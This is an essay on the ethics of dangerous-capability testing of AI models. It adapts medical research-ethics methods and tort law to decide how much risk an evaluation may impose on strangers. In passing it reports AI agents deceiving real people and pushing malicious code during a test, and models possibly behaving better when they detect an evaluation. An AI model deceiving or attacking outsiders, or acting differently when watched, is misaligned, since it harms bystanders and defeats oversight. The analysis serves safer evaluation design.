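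A committee can check for equipoise by reading the protocol and the published evidence and, if necessary, consulting independent clinicians. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, the committee should ask whether experts would still disagree if they all knew that evidence. This test doesn't work for a research-only biopsy, which no doctor would recommend for the patient's own good, so the committee has to judge the biopsy by what the researchers will learn from it.

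### The net-risks test

The net-risks test assesses all the interventions in a study the same way, without sorting them first. In the version that Bernabe and colleagues describe, a committee minimises the risks of each intervention and then asks whether its possible clinical benefit to the participant makes up for those risks. If so, the intervention is acceptable. If not, the committee asks whether the net risk is low enough and whether the intervention's social value justifies it. Finally, the committee adds up the net risks of all the interventions and checks that the total isn't excessive.

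The committee finds the net risk by comparing an intervention with the available alternatives, including doing nothing. Suppose a standard drug cures 90 children in 100 and doctors expect an experimental one to cure 80. Most children who take the experimental drug will get better, but the ten lost cures still count as net risk. The same drug might pose no net risk where children would otherwise get no treatment.

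Wendler works through an imaginary malaria trial in which all the children get the standard treatment and half also get an experimental drug. The researchers also want extra blood samples. The committee reviewing the trial can ignore the standard treatment, because the children would have had it anyway. It compares the experimental drug with the alternatives, using what doctors already know about the drug. The extra samples can't help the children, so all of their risk is net risk, and the committee compares it with the daily risks of an average healthy child.

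There is no formula for deciding whether a benefit makes up for a risk. Wendler suggests asking whether an informed clinician would recommend the intervention to potential participants, which at least gives the committee a definite point of view to take.

Rid and Wendler (2011), in *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research*, expanded the test to seven steps, arguing that existing guidelines were so vague that committees judged risk unsystematically. A committee now starts by checking that the study has sound methods and at least minimal social value. Surprisingly, the sixth step has the committee ask whether the potential benefits of other interventions in the study justify an intervention's net risk, which seems to allow the package deal that separate justification was meant to rule out.

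### The dispute between them

Wendler and Franklin Miller object to component analysis mainly because they consider the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures unclear. A scan may guide a patient's treatment and also supply data for the study. A patient given a placebo gets close attention but no active drug, and it is hard to say whether that offers a prospect of direct benefit. Wendler and Miller think that this difficulty in classifying procedures confuses committees and can block valuable research with acceptable risks.

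Weijer and Paul Miller replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007). Critics of component analysis had faced a challenge to come up with an alternative that would do five things:

- protect research subjects
- allow clinical research to proceed
- explain how physicians may offer their patients a place in a trial
- deal with studies that contain a mixture of interventions
- set standards by which committees can evaluate risks and benefits consistently

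The reply's conclusion that the net-risks test meets none of the five demands seems too harsh. A committee that minimises risks and rejects excessive ones gives participants some protection, and the test handles mixed studies naturally. The two sides' real disagreement is over the third demand. Under equipoise, a doctor can't offer a patient a treatment that the profession considers slightly worse. The net-risks test might allow it if the loss were small and the knowledge valuable.

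This reflects a disagreement about whether a researcher owes participants what a doctor owes patients. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 for a "non-exploitation" framework, under which researchers must avoid excessive risks and make sure participants understand that they are volunteering for an experiment rather than getting personal care. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, a 2026 paper on cancer trials, still presents this framework and Weijer's as competing options.

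Both methods have trouble meeting the demand for consistent standards. Under one, net risks must be "sufficiently low", and under the other, risks must be "reasonable". Two careful committees could apply either term to the same study and disagree.

Bernabe and colleagues think the problem is more basic, because both methods combine four tasks that risk specialists keep separate. The first is analysis, which means finding out what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences. The second is evaluation, which means comparing those risks with a stated criterion. The third is treatment, which means changing the plan to reduce the risks, and the last is deciding whether to go ahead. A committee that meets for a few hours can't do all four properly and ends up relying on intuition.

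Bernabe and colleagues would leave the analysis to the study's sponsor. The committee would compare the sponsor's evaluation with its own and then decide. They also suggest that reviewers score and weight each risk and benefit numerically, mainly to show exactly where they disagree. The proposal is sensible, but one of its four authors worked for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and a sponsor that wants its study approved has a reason to understate the risks. AI companies would have the same incentive.

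### A cyber evaluation taken apart

No published work appears to apply either method to dangerous-capability experiments. The nearest proposal, *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like*, is about guiding experiments on AIs that matter morally or strategically. The breakdown below is therefore an extrapolation and uses an imaginary evaluation.

A testing team wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. The target is a simulated network, as it was in AISI's July test. The team plans 100 runs of up to three days each. The model's filters will be off, it will have live internet access, and nobody will be watching. The team will then publish everything, including the prompts and tools that got the best results. As a whole, the plan looks good because the results could determine whether the developer releases the model, and most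 of the runs will probably harm nobody.

The team learns a lot more with the filters switched off, because a test with them on would measure the model and its filters together, and attackers often get past filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems, and points out that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that giving outside evaluators deeper access can reduce false negatives (dangerous abilities that a test misses) but can also create security problems.

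Turning off the filters adds the risk that the agent will attempt things it would otherwise have refused, and that somebody could steal the unfiltered configuration. A safer substitute is to leave the filters on and record how far the agent gets before they stop it, but then the team doesn't learn what the agent would do past that point, which is what the team most wants to know. This part of the plan is fairly easy to justify if the network is sealed.

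Live internet access is harder to justify because it puts strangers directly at risk, though it also gives the agent the tools and reach of a real attacker. The team could instead supply local copies of the tools, imitation websites and simulated people. This imitation never has the variety of the real internet, and the agent may realise that it is in a test.

That second weakness has already made some results difficult to interpret. In follow-up tests, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

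Even so, a simulated target can reveal much about what a model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so agents had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended. With their cyber safeguards off, two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test gave a clear answer to the kind of question the imaginary team is asking, without using a real victim.

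Splitting internet access further also helps. If an agent is connected so that it can download tools, only downloading is justified, not sending messages to strangers or contributing to their projects. AISI has been moving in this direction by building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges. Sealing or restricting a network still doesn't remove the risk entirely. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who say that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the strongest models.

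On this view, the value of a long run does not justify leaving the agent unattended. Length adds knowledge because some attacks take days and a short run would miss them. Leaving the agent unattended adds almost no knowledge but considerable risk. If a person or a monitoring program watches and steps in only when the agent goes out of bounds, nearly all the results stay the same. The researchers lose mostly staff time and the chance to see what the agent would have done next. AISI concluded after the July incident that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the agents' behaviour sooner.

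Detailed publication lets other researchers check the work and helps defenders prepare, but it also gives attackers a tested method for getting more out of a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities, where sharing a finding may be in everyone's interest, from methods that elicit more dangerous capabilities, which could be sensitive to share. The team could publish what the model achieved and give the prompts and tools only to vetted researchers. Most people would then have to take some of the findings on trust. Neither method was designed to treat publication as a procedure, because a medical paper rarely endangers anyone, but a committee could still treat it as one.

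Component analysis would therefore approve the unfiltered model on a sealed network and the long runs with monitoring. It would probably reject the unrestricted internet connection and the full publication of methods. The net-risks test gives the same result in a slightly different way. Its first step is to minimise risk, which rules out unattended runs. A stranger who was not a target would be left alone, so all the remaining risk to them is net risk, and each part must have enough social value of its own to justify its risk.

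A committee that approves only parts with a stated purpose will sometimes lose a discovery that nobody expected, and medicine accepts the same loss. Arguably, July's most important discovery came from the part that the committee would have cut. On a sealed network, AISI would not have learned that an agent would try to deceive real people. But the testers hadn't set out to learn this, so the discovery could not have justified the risk in advance. Järviniemi and colleagues later observed similar behaviour in simulation, which suggests that the team could have looked for it without involving strangers, although the later researchers already knew what to look for.

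### Which parts of the methods carry over

Neither method was designed to assess risks to people outside the study. Slides from an NIH course define risks as bad things that can happen to participants, and list third parties and aggregate risks separately as "related issues".

Clinical equipoise doesn't apply to these experiments. It requires uncertainty about which option is better for the person exposed, and nobody doubts that a software maintainer is better off without a malicious agent. Experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, but that is uncertainty about the answer to the research question. No one is treating the maintainer, so every part of the test is non-therapeutic for them. In medicine, the two methods differ over where to draw the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic parts, but here that dispute mostly disappears.

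Companies that agree to let an agent attack their systems are a partial exception. They benefit directly by getting a list of their own weaknesses, which might justify some of the risk to them, but it can't justify any risk to their customers or to other companies that the agent reaches by accident.

Medical researchers have met something like the third-party problem in cluster trials, which assign whole clinics or communities to an intervention instead of individual patients. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a British trial in which messages encouraging family doctors to order fewer X-rays cut requests by a fifth. The researchers didn't ask the patients for consent, partly because they couldn't identify in advance which patients the messages would affect. An AI tester could give much the same reason for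 not asking software maintainers for consent, though advice to a doctor is a far milder intervention than an unfiltered agent. Weijer and colleagues admit that the ethics of such indirect effects is not well understood.

*The Ottawa Statement*, a set of guidelines for cluster trials, adapts component analysis by counting any part of the experimental intervention as therapeutic, including a lesson or a health campaign. Using this definition in AI testing would be a mistake. In a cyber evaluation, the experimental intervention is the unfiltered agent, so the most dangerous part of the experiment would be judged as a treatment, even though the people at risk don't benefit from it.

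The cap for vulnerable people is also hard to apply, because component analysis doesn't settle whether software maintainers count as vulnerable. Weijer and colleagues give children, incapable adults, prisoners and pregnant women as examples of vulnerable groups. Maintainers aren't on that list, but like small children they have no opportunity to consent. If a committee treats them as vulnerable, their risk may be no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, and the committee must reject live internet access no matter what the team would learn. Otherwise, the risk only has to be reasonable. Component analysis can therefore be nearly as strict as a minimal-risk ceiling or much looser, depending on how the committee classifies maintainers.

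The net-risks test also sets no limit on the risk to strangers who haven't agreed to take it. Wendler lists several proposals for how much net risk competent adults may take on. One lets them decide, with no limit. Others compare research with organ donation or the routine risks of firefighting. But donors and firefighters have chosen to take those risks, so the comparisons don't show how much risk a researcher may impose on a stranger.

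Being the target is a pure loss for the maintainer, even if the test as a whole leaves the maintainer better off. A tester might compare the test with its alternatives and argue that the net risk is small, because without the test the developer might release a dangerous model, which would leave the maintainer worse off than the test would. But the maintainer would get the same protection if the agent had targeted somebody else, or a simulated person.

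The rule that each part of an experiment must be justified separately also applies to dangerous-capability experiments, and it is stricter for third parties than for patients. For patients, Rid and Wendler's sixth step allows the potential benefits of one intervention to justify the net risks of another. Third parties get no direct benefit from any part of a cyber evaluation, so the knowledge each part adds must justify that part's risk.

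AISI has in effect adopted this rule for one part of its tests, since it will now treat internet access as something that "must be actively justified rather than a default". The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing its test design. The update doesn't mention component analysis, but the changes are close to what that method would have recommended.

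### Risks that interact

Reviewing each part separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. An unfiltered agent on a sealed network may threaten almost nobody, and the same may be true of a filtered agent with internet access. An unfiltered agent with internet access could be far more dangerous than you would expect from the two separate risks. The table gives an invented example of the number of runs, out of 1,000, in which an agent attacks somebody outside the test. Only the last figure has any basis in experience, since it is close to the rate in July.

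| | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | 0 | 1 |
| Live internet | 2 | 80 |

Compared with the safest design, switching off the filters alone adds 1 attack and opening internet access alone adds 2. A committee that assessed each change separately would expect a total of 3 attacks from making both, but the total is 80, 77 of which come from the combination.

The order of review also changes which part looks dangerous. If the committee considers the internet connection first and assumes the filters are on, it attributes 2 attacks to the connection and 78 to removing the filters. If it starts with the filters, it attributes 1 attack to removing them and 79 to the connection. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing up a joint effect, averages each part's contribution over all possible orders. Here it assigns 39.5 attacks to removing the filters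 and 40.5 to the internet connection.

That may be a fair way to assign blame afterwards, but the committee needs to know how much safer the actual plan would be without a given part. Sealing the network would prevent 79 attacks, and restoring the filters would prevent 78. Either change would remove nearly all the risk, so the team can keep whichever part it would learn more from. For a test of maximum ability, that means leaving the filters off and sealing the network.

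Medical ethicists know that interventions can interact. Wendler warns that an added malaria drug may be more toxic in combination with other medicines than alone, and that children who already give a lot of blood for their own care are more likely to become anaemic if researchers take more. A committee using the net-risks test should therefore judge each intervention in the setting where the researchers will use it. The test works reasonably well if the committee does this. If the committee instead estimated each risk in isolation and added up the results, it would still get 3 in the example.

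Component analysis is weaker at limiting a study's total risk. As Bernabe and colleagues describe it, the committee approves the study once every component has passed, without separately checking the total. The total matters even when the components don't interact. If each run on the sealed network independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming an outsider, 100 runs have a nearly 1 in 10 chance of doing so at least once.

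Removing one part at a time can also mislead a committee when two parts create the same risk. Suppose an agent could reach strangers through either an internet connection or a shared online account. Closing one route would leave the other open, so the committee would see no safety benefit in removing either and would wrongly keep both, unless it also considered removing them together.

What a team learns from one part of an experiment can also depend on the other parts. Internet access might reveal a lot about an agent's full ability when its filters are off, but little if the filters are on and the agent refuses to attack anything. The value of internet access then can't be assessed on its own, so the rule that each part must justify its own risk is difficult to apply literally.

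The best fix is probably to compare complete designs. The imaginary evaluation has five parts (no filters, internet access, long runs, no supervision and full publication), so if the team can include or omit each one, there are 32 possible versions. A committee could reject any version if another would produce nearly the same knowledge with much less risk. This preserves the point of the package-deal rule, because the committee could compare a design containing a needless risk with a safer version that leaves it out. It also catches dangerous combinations. A committee could manage 32 versions, especially as many are obviously pointless, but ten parts would give 1,024, and it would have to focus on the combinations most likely to be dangerous.

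The testers know the system, so finding those combinations is their job. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends threat modelling, in which an organisation works out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That is good advice for a committee too, because in the table, the number of attacks under a plan that relies on a single safeguard rises from 1 or 2 to 80 if that safeguard fails.

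AISI also attributes the July incident to a combination of conditions. Besides the open connection and the faulty prompt, the task was difficult, no one had built monitoring for the evaluation, and the agents had no specific instruction to leave people alone. A committee might reasonably have accepted most of these conditions for an older model. Because a model's abilities interact with everything else in the plan, approval of a design for one model shouldn't automatically carry over to the next.

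## The view that risk must be reasonable, with no fixed ceiling

Component analysis and the net-risks test both end with a judgement of whether the remaining risk is reasonable, or low enough, for what the researchers will learn. For studies on consenting adults, American law relies mainly on that judgement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, which sets out the Common Rule's conditions, a committee first checks that the researchers have minimised the risks. The remaining risks must then be "reasonable in relation to" the anticipated benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge, but the rule sets no maximum.

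The standard's wording fits AI tests poorly in two ways. It covers only "risks to subjects", and AISI's July evaluation had no subjects, so a committee applying it literally would have found no risks to weigh. It also excludes the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, and this might exclude harm by an attacker who copies a published elicitation method. To be usable for dangerous-capability experiments, the standard would have to cover risks to third parties, as the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch has proposed for research in general. It would probably also have to cover the misuse of results.

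### The case against a fixed limit

In *Limits to research risks* (2009), Franklin Miller, who helped devise the net-risks test, and Steven Joffe, a children's cancer specialist, asked whether some level of net risk is too high for an informed, consenting adult no matter what the study might teach. They found no principle that could set such a level in advance without being arbitrary.

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote after the trial of Nazi doctors, is the obvious candidate for a fixed ceiling on risk. It forbids experiments where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, except perhaps when the experimenters are also subjects. Miller and Joffe point out that the Code doesn't specify how likely death must be to make a study impermissible, or whether the value of the knowledge matters.

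The exception refers to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in Cuba around 1900. Reed's team exposed volunteers to mosquitoes suspected of carrying the disease, and injected some with blood from patients. Yellow fever killed between 10% and 60% of the people who caught it, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one of the researchers, who had experimented on himself, died. Almost any fixed ceiling would have ruled out these experiments. Miller and Joffe think that comparable risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency, for example if volunteers agreed to catch avian influenza to speed up a vaccine that could save millions of people. They would count only the risk an experiment adds to what volunteers already face from the epidemic.

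Miller and Joffe also make a more ordinary comparison, with living organ donation. Surgeons remove a kidney, or part of a liver or lung, from a healthy person to benefit someone else, and the donor's risk of death is roughly 0.03% to 0.5%. Miller and Joffe then imagine volunteers giving the same organs to a laboratory that studies how to preserve organs for transplant. The operation is just as dangerous, yet an ethics committee would hesitate to allow it. They explain that a transplant is very likely to help its recipient, whereas any one experiment may fail or produce results that never reach a patient. Medical research as a whole has improved health enormously, but this doesn't show that a particular study will.

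Miller and Joffe therefore reject a fixed limit but are cautious about high risks, partly because deaths in research can also damage public confidence. The same caution is appropriate for AI tests. AISI's July runs were meant to compare two cyber ranges, which was useful work. Although testing frontier models may well prevent disasters, a committee should have weighed the risks of those runs against the value of that comparison, not against the value of AI safety in general.

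### Comparison with other dangerous work

The philosopher Alex John London thinks a limit is possible. His book *For the Common Good* (2022) focuses mainly on people's basic interests, roughly what anyone needs to form and pursue a life plan. He thinks research may put these interests at risk without a compensating benefit to the participant, but only up to the level of risk that society accepts in activities with a similar structure.

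London uses three features to identify such activities:

- Their main purpose is to help others, and people would find them more attractive if they were safer. This excludes motor racing.
- The people at risk depend on somebody with more knowledge, whose interests may differ from theirs.
- A public body oversees the activity, and the safety rules work in practice. Coal mining fails this test if the mines keep breaking the rules.

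Volunteer firefighters and paramedics are similar to research participants, though they depend less on an expert's decisions. London would therefore set the upper bound at the routine risks of those jobs, not the worst ones. Below that bound, risk must still be proportionate, so an early study should expose people to less danger than one whose results doctors can apply directly.

Miller and Joffe argued against an earlier version of this proposal that people's acceptance of a risk does not justify it, which is also the critics' objection to using daily life as a baseline. A committee that takes a tolerated job as its benchmark has assumed an answer to the question it was supposed to settle. The third feature on London's list deals with badly run activities, but London also concedes that choosing comparators is a value judgement. A committee therefore needs some view of acceptable risk before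 it can choose a comparator, so the ceiling is less independent of that view than it first appears. The comparison is still a useful check, because a researcher who wants to impose more risk than a fire chief would ask of volunteers ought to be able to explain why.

### What consent can authorise

Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, try to derive the limit on risk from consent itself. They are dissatisfied with arguments from public trust because these imply that a very dangerous study could become acceptable if the researchers kept it secret or if a war distracted the public.

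When people consent, they waive a right and so make permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. A guest, for example, would be trespassing without an invitation. But nobody can make slavery permissible by agreeing to it, or authorise someone else to play Russian roulette with them. Segal and Wendler offer two explanations. One is that people make mistakes, and would be worse off if they could authorise anything at all. The other is that respecting people includes taking seriously their interest in staying alive, so it can be disrespectful to do something to them even if they agree to it.

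Segal and Wendler illustrate the limit with a hypothetical study that enrols ten adults, gives each a 50% chance of dying, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the expected deaths. They think the study would still be wrong, and most people would surely agree.

To find the limit in a real case, Segal and Wendler start with the risk that rules allow for people who can't consent, which is minimal or slightly more, and ask how much further consent can extend it. Their example is a kidney biopsy done purely for research. They put its risk of death at 0.0125% to 0.3%, against 0.03% to 0.06% for donating a kidney, and conclude that adults who may consent to donation may also consent to a biopsy. The two risks match only loosely, since the highest estimate for a biopsy is five times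 the highest for donation, although that estimate comes from people with kidney disease and the risk for healthy volunteers may be lower. Segal and Wendler don't offer a general number. They argue that moral theory can explain why a limit exists but can't settle whether it should be 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 10,000.

### Studies that infect volunteers

The most active debate about limits concerns human infection studies, also called challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a 2026 survey of the arguments by Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, cites a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021. The trials had more than 15,000 participants, with 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent injuries. Most regulators set no ceiling on risk in these studies, and this evidently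 hasn't led to reckless trials, but researchers have mostly avoided diseases that would test the principle.

Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe three ways to judge riskier trials. A committee can compare the risk with that of accepted activities, consult the affected community, or weigh risks against benefits without a threshold. The community may be stricter than the experts. In a British survey, the public was less willing than experts to let volunteers join risky trials.

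Comparisons with accepted activities depend heavily on the period chosen. The bioethicist David Resnik has proposed a maximum 1% chance of serious harm such as death or permanent disability. That is close to an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 95, but at least 3,000 times the risk of an ordinary car ride, which is at most 1 in 300,000.

Even with agreed benchmarks, a comparison can go wrong. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues imagine a dengue trial with a 0.02% chance of a serious adverse event, and suggest that comparison might rule it out as borderline. But they compare it with organ donation, which has at least a 0.03% risk of death, and earlier infection trials, in which just under 0.2% of participants had serious adverse events. The dengue trial is safer than either, so these figures are no reason for extra caution, though the lack of a guaranteed rescue treatment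 may be.

A group led by Bridget Williams proposed a sliding scale in a 2023 report on pandemic ethics. In a low-risk study, the expected benefit to the population has only to equal the expected harm to participants. A medium-risk study needs 100 times as much benefit as harm, and a high-risk one needs at least 1,000 times. Once the risk to each participant, *r*, exceeds 1%, the required ratio rises with its square:

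Required benefit ÷ harm = 1,000 × (*r* ÷ 1%)²

On this scale, a 10% risk of death requires a benefit 100,000 times the harm. The scale would rule out Segal and Wendler's study even without a fixed ceiling. At the study's 50% risk, the required ratio is 2.5 million. Five of the ten participants would be expected to die, so the expected benefit would have to equal 12.5 million lives. Since the study has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, success would have to be worth 125 billion lives, many times the world's population. The group presented the scale as a starting point for discussion, and its exact numbers are fairly arbitrary, but it shows that a standard can become very demanding without setting an absolute limit.

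### When nobody has consented

All of these arguments are about volunteers. A blog post, *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), gives a simple version of the no-ceiling view, in which the risk need only be proportionate to the social value "given informed consent". It appeals to beneficence (promoting the overall good) and autonomy (respecting people's choices about their own lives). Beneficence might still support a test that exposes strangers to risk, but autonomy does not.

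Miller and Joffe restrict their argument to consenting adults, and their comparison with organ donors, who choose their risk, doesn't extend to strangers put at risk by an AI experiment. Their warning that the value of a single study is uncertain still applies and, if anything, matters more for these experiments, because the study's value has to justify the risk without the strangers' consent.

London contrasts two firefighters. Sam volunteers for the work and takes pride in it, while Pat is an artist whom the town conscripts because Pat is fit. London wants research to treat everybody like Sam and rejects the reasoning that would justify conscripting Pat. The software maintainer in the July evaluation was in a worse position than Pat because, unlike Pat, the maintainer did not know about the risk.

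A committee could still adapt London's test by looking for activities that endanger bystanders for other people's sake. One plausible example is an ambulance speeding through a red light. Pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk, but the driver is trained, the siren warns them, and any of them may need an ambulance one day. Everybody online similarly has a stake in knowing what frontier models can do. But an ambulance is usually on its way to or from a patient, whereas a cyber evaluation may help nobody and gives its targets no warning. This comparison extends London's idea and is not in the book. It might justify slightly more than minimal risk to strangers, though probably not a sustained attack on one of them.

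The argument from consent allows testers to impose the least risk. Segal and Wendler go beyond the baseline because participants consent, so without consent the limit stays at minimal risk or a minor increase over it. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, citing international guidelines, also list minimal risk as a possible cap on research without consent. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* finds a stricter rule in pre-2000 versions of the Declaration of Helsinki, the world medical profession's main statement on research ethics. On its reading, research that offers participants no medical benefit could never expose competent people to risk without their free and informed consent, however valuable the results.

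Rules for participants should not necessarily apply unchanged to bystanders. Drivers impose small risks on strangers every day without asking them. The low limit for children also exists largely because children can't protect their own interests, whereas the maintainer was able to do so in July by refusing the agent's code. But the maintainer could only refuse an attack that was visible, and many people would not have recognised it.

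Infection researchers have also had to consider bystanders, because a volunteer may pass on the disease. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases* discusses a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus. An ethics panel was mainly concerned about the trial's uncertain social value in a crowded field and the potentially high risk to participants and third parties. Within a year, Zika outbreaks had declined so much that an ordinary vaccine trial would have been extremely difficult, which made the value of an infection trial clearer. The paper suggests that riskier trials may be best reserved for when other options have run out. AI testers could follow the same rule and open a live internet connection only after tests on replicas had failed to answer their question.

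### The negligence test

Tort law, under which people sue others for harming them, was developed largely for strangers who never agreed to a risk. Its negligence test is probably the closest legal relative of the reasonable-risk standard. The best-known statement of it comes from an American judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

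B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use. The modern version compares the cost of an extra precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

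Suppose a team plans 100 runs of a cyber test with live internet access and is deciding whether to run them offline instead. With live access, 8% of runs lead to an attack, one attack in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victims $2 million. These numbers are all hypothetical, although the 8% is close to the rate AISI saw in July.

| | Live internet | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack on an outsider, per run | 8% | 0.1% |
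| Expected attacks in 100 runs | 8 | 0.1 |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $320,000 | $4,000 |

Going offline prevents an expected loss of $316,000. If the only burden is the $100,000 cost of local copies of the tools and websites, the team should go offline. But an offline test is less realistic, and the lost knowledge adds to the burden. The team should still go offline if that knowledge is worth less than $216,000. If it is worth $1 million, the total burden is $1.1 million, and under the formula the team may use the live connection. The answer therefore depends on what a test is worth, which is very hard to measure, and on how capable the agent is. If one attack in ten succeeded, going offline would prevent an expected loss of $1.58 million, and the team should do so even with the $1.1 million burden.

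The team may not have to go offline if a cheaper precaution is available. Suppose a monitoring program costs $20,000 and stops nine attacks in ten. It cuts the expected loss from $320,000 to $32,000, so the team clearly has to run it. Going offline as well would then cost at least $100,000 and prevent at most another $32,000 of loss, so the team would no longer have to do it. There would still be a 55% chance that at least one attack got past the monitor and reached a stranger. A committee applying the minimal-risk standard would reject this plan, but the team would be acting reasonably under the negligence test.

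The formula adds up money without regard to who pays. If a precaution would cost a developer $100,000 and save strangers $90,000, the developer may skip it, and the strangers would get no compensation for the resulting harm in a negligence case. For blasting, courts often make the people who use explosives pay for the damage even if they were careful. That seems a fairer model for an unfiltered agent on the open internet, because the tester would then have to count the strangers' losses as its own. The formula also deals badly with some wrongs that cause no financial loss. A maintainer who sees through a deception may lose no money and still have a legitimate complaint.

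Some alignment researchers also weigh the risks of dangerous tests against their benefits. In one online debate, a critic compared the case for deliberately producing misbehaviour in small models with the case for gain-of-function research. A defender replied that many such experiments carry no risk of a leak, for example when a weak model learns to get around a weak overseer. The defender accepted that training a model on tasks close to a dangerous capability carries real risk, but thought it could still be worthwhile because the alternative might be a world full of potentially catastrophic systems that nobody had checked. The defender also conceded that researchers tend to underestimate the dangers of their own work, partly because the least worried people choose to do it, and so favoured outside oversight.

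### Whether a large enough benefit can justify anything

The main objection to having no fixed ceiling is that a large enough benefit could justify any risk. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues acknowledge that, without a threshold, an infection study with a substantial risk of death could in theory be permissible. Defenders can reply that this case is extreme and unlikely. Researchers don't use pathogens that are likely to kill, participants give informed consent, and doctors screen out anyone at special risk. A very dangerous study would also need strong evidence of an enormous benefit, which medical researchers can rarely provide beforehand.

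Much of this reply fails for dangerous-capability experiments. Bystanders give no consent, and nobody screens them, so an agent could reach a hospital as easily as it could reach a hobbyist. Infection researchers can choose a mild strain, but AI testers most need to know about the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous to test.

The demand for strong evidence also applies to AI experiments, but testers can easily evade it because the benefit they claim may be the prevention of a catastrophe. A team might claim that its experiment has a 1 in 1 million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people. The expected benefit would be 1,000 lives, which on a simple weighing would justify an experiment expected to kill 999. Nobody could show that the right figure was 1 in 1 million rather than 1 in 1 billion, which would reduce the expected benefit to one life. The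 sliding scale for infection studies helps because it requires far more benefit than harm, but a team could meet that requirement by guessing a larger benefit.

A committee can guard against this by comparing complete designs and counting only the benefits an experiment adds beyond those of the safest design. Most of the value of preventing a catastrophe comes from a whole programme of testing, not from a live internet connection in one evaluation. AISI's July design would probably have failed the reasonable-risk standard applied this way, as it would have failed component analysis.

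Some experiments might pass even this stricter review and still be very dangerous, for instance if only a live test could show whether a model about to be released can spread by itself. Miller and Joffe would accept that a committee might get such a case wrong, either by exposing people to undue harm or by blocking valuable research. These mistakes are easier to accept when the people at risk are volunteers, who can refuse if they think the committee has overestimated the benefit.

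## The view that catastrophic risk needs a numerical ceiling

Under the reasonable-risk standard, a team can try to justify a very dangerous experiment by claiming that it might prevent a bigger disaster. A numerical ceiling rules out that argument by setting a maximum risk in advance, for instance a 1 in 1 million chance per year that a testing programme causes a disaster that kills a million people. An experiment that would exceed the limit doesn't go ahead, however much researchers might learn from it.

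### The case for a stated number

Judging risk one person at a time, as the minimal-risk standard does, works badly when a single accident could kill a large share of humanity. A 1 in 1 million chance of killing everybody is a small risk for each person, but across 8 billion people the expected loss is 8,000 lives.

Weighing total harm against total benefit would count those deaths, but it might treat them as 8,000 separate accidents. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. People who answer yes care about the loss of all future generations, which a count of deaths leaves out.

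Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give practical reasons for stating a number. A company that fixes its limit before estimating the risk can't decide afterwards that whatever estimate it gets is acceptable. It can also measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending most of its safety budget on the smaller danger.

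A limit still gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that different assessors estimate separate steps on the path to harm. A ceiling is probably harder to abuse than a rule that weighs benefits. Outsiders have much more to examine in a claim about how a sealed network might fail than in a claim that an experiment may save the world.

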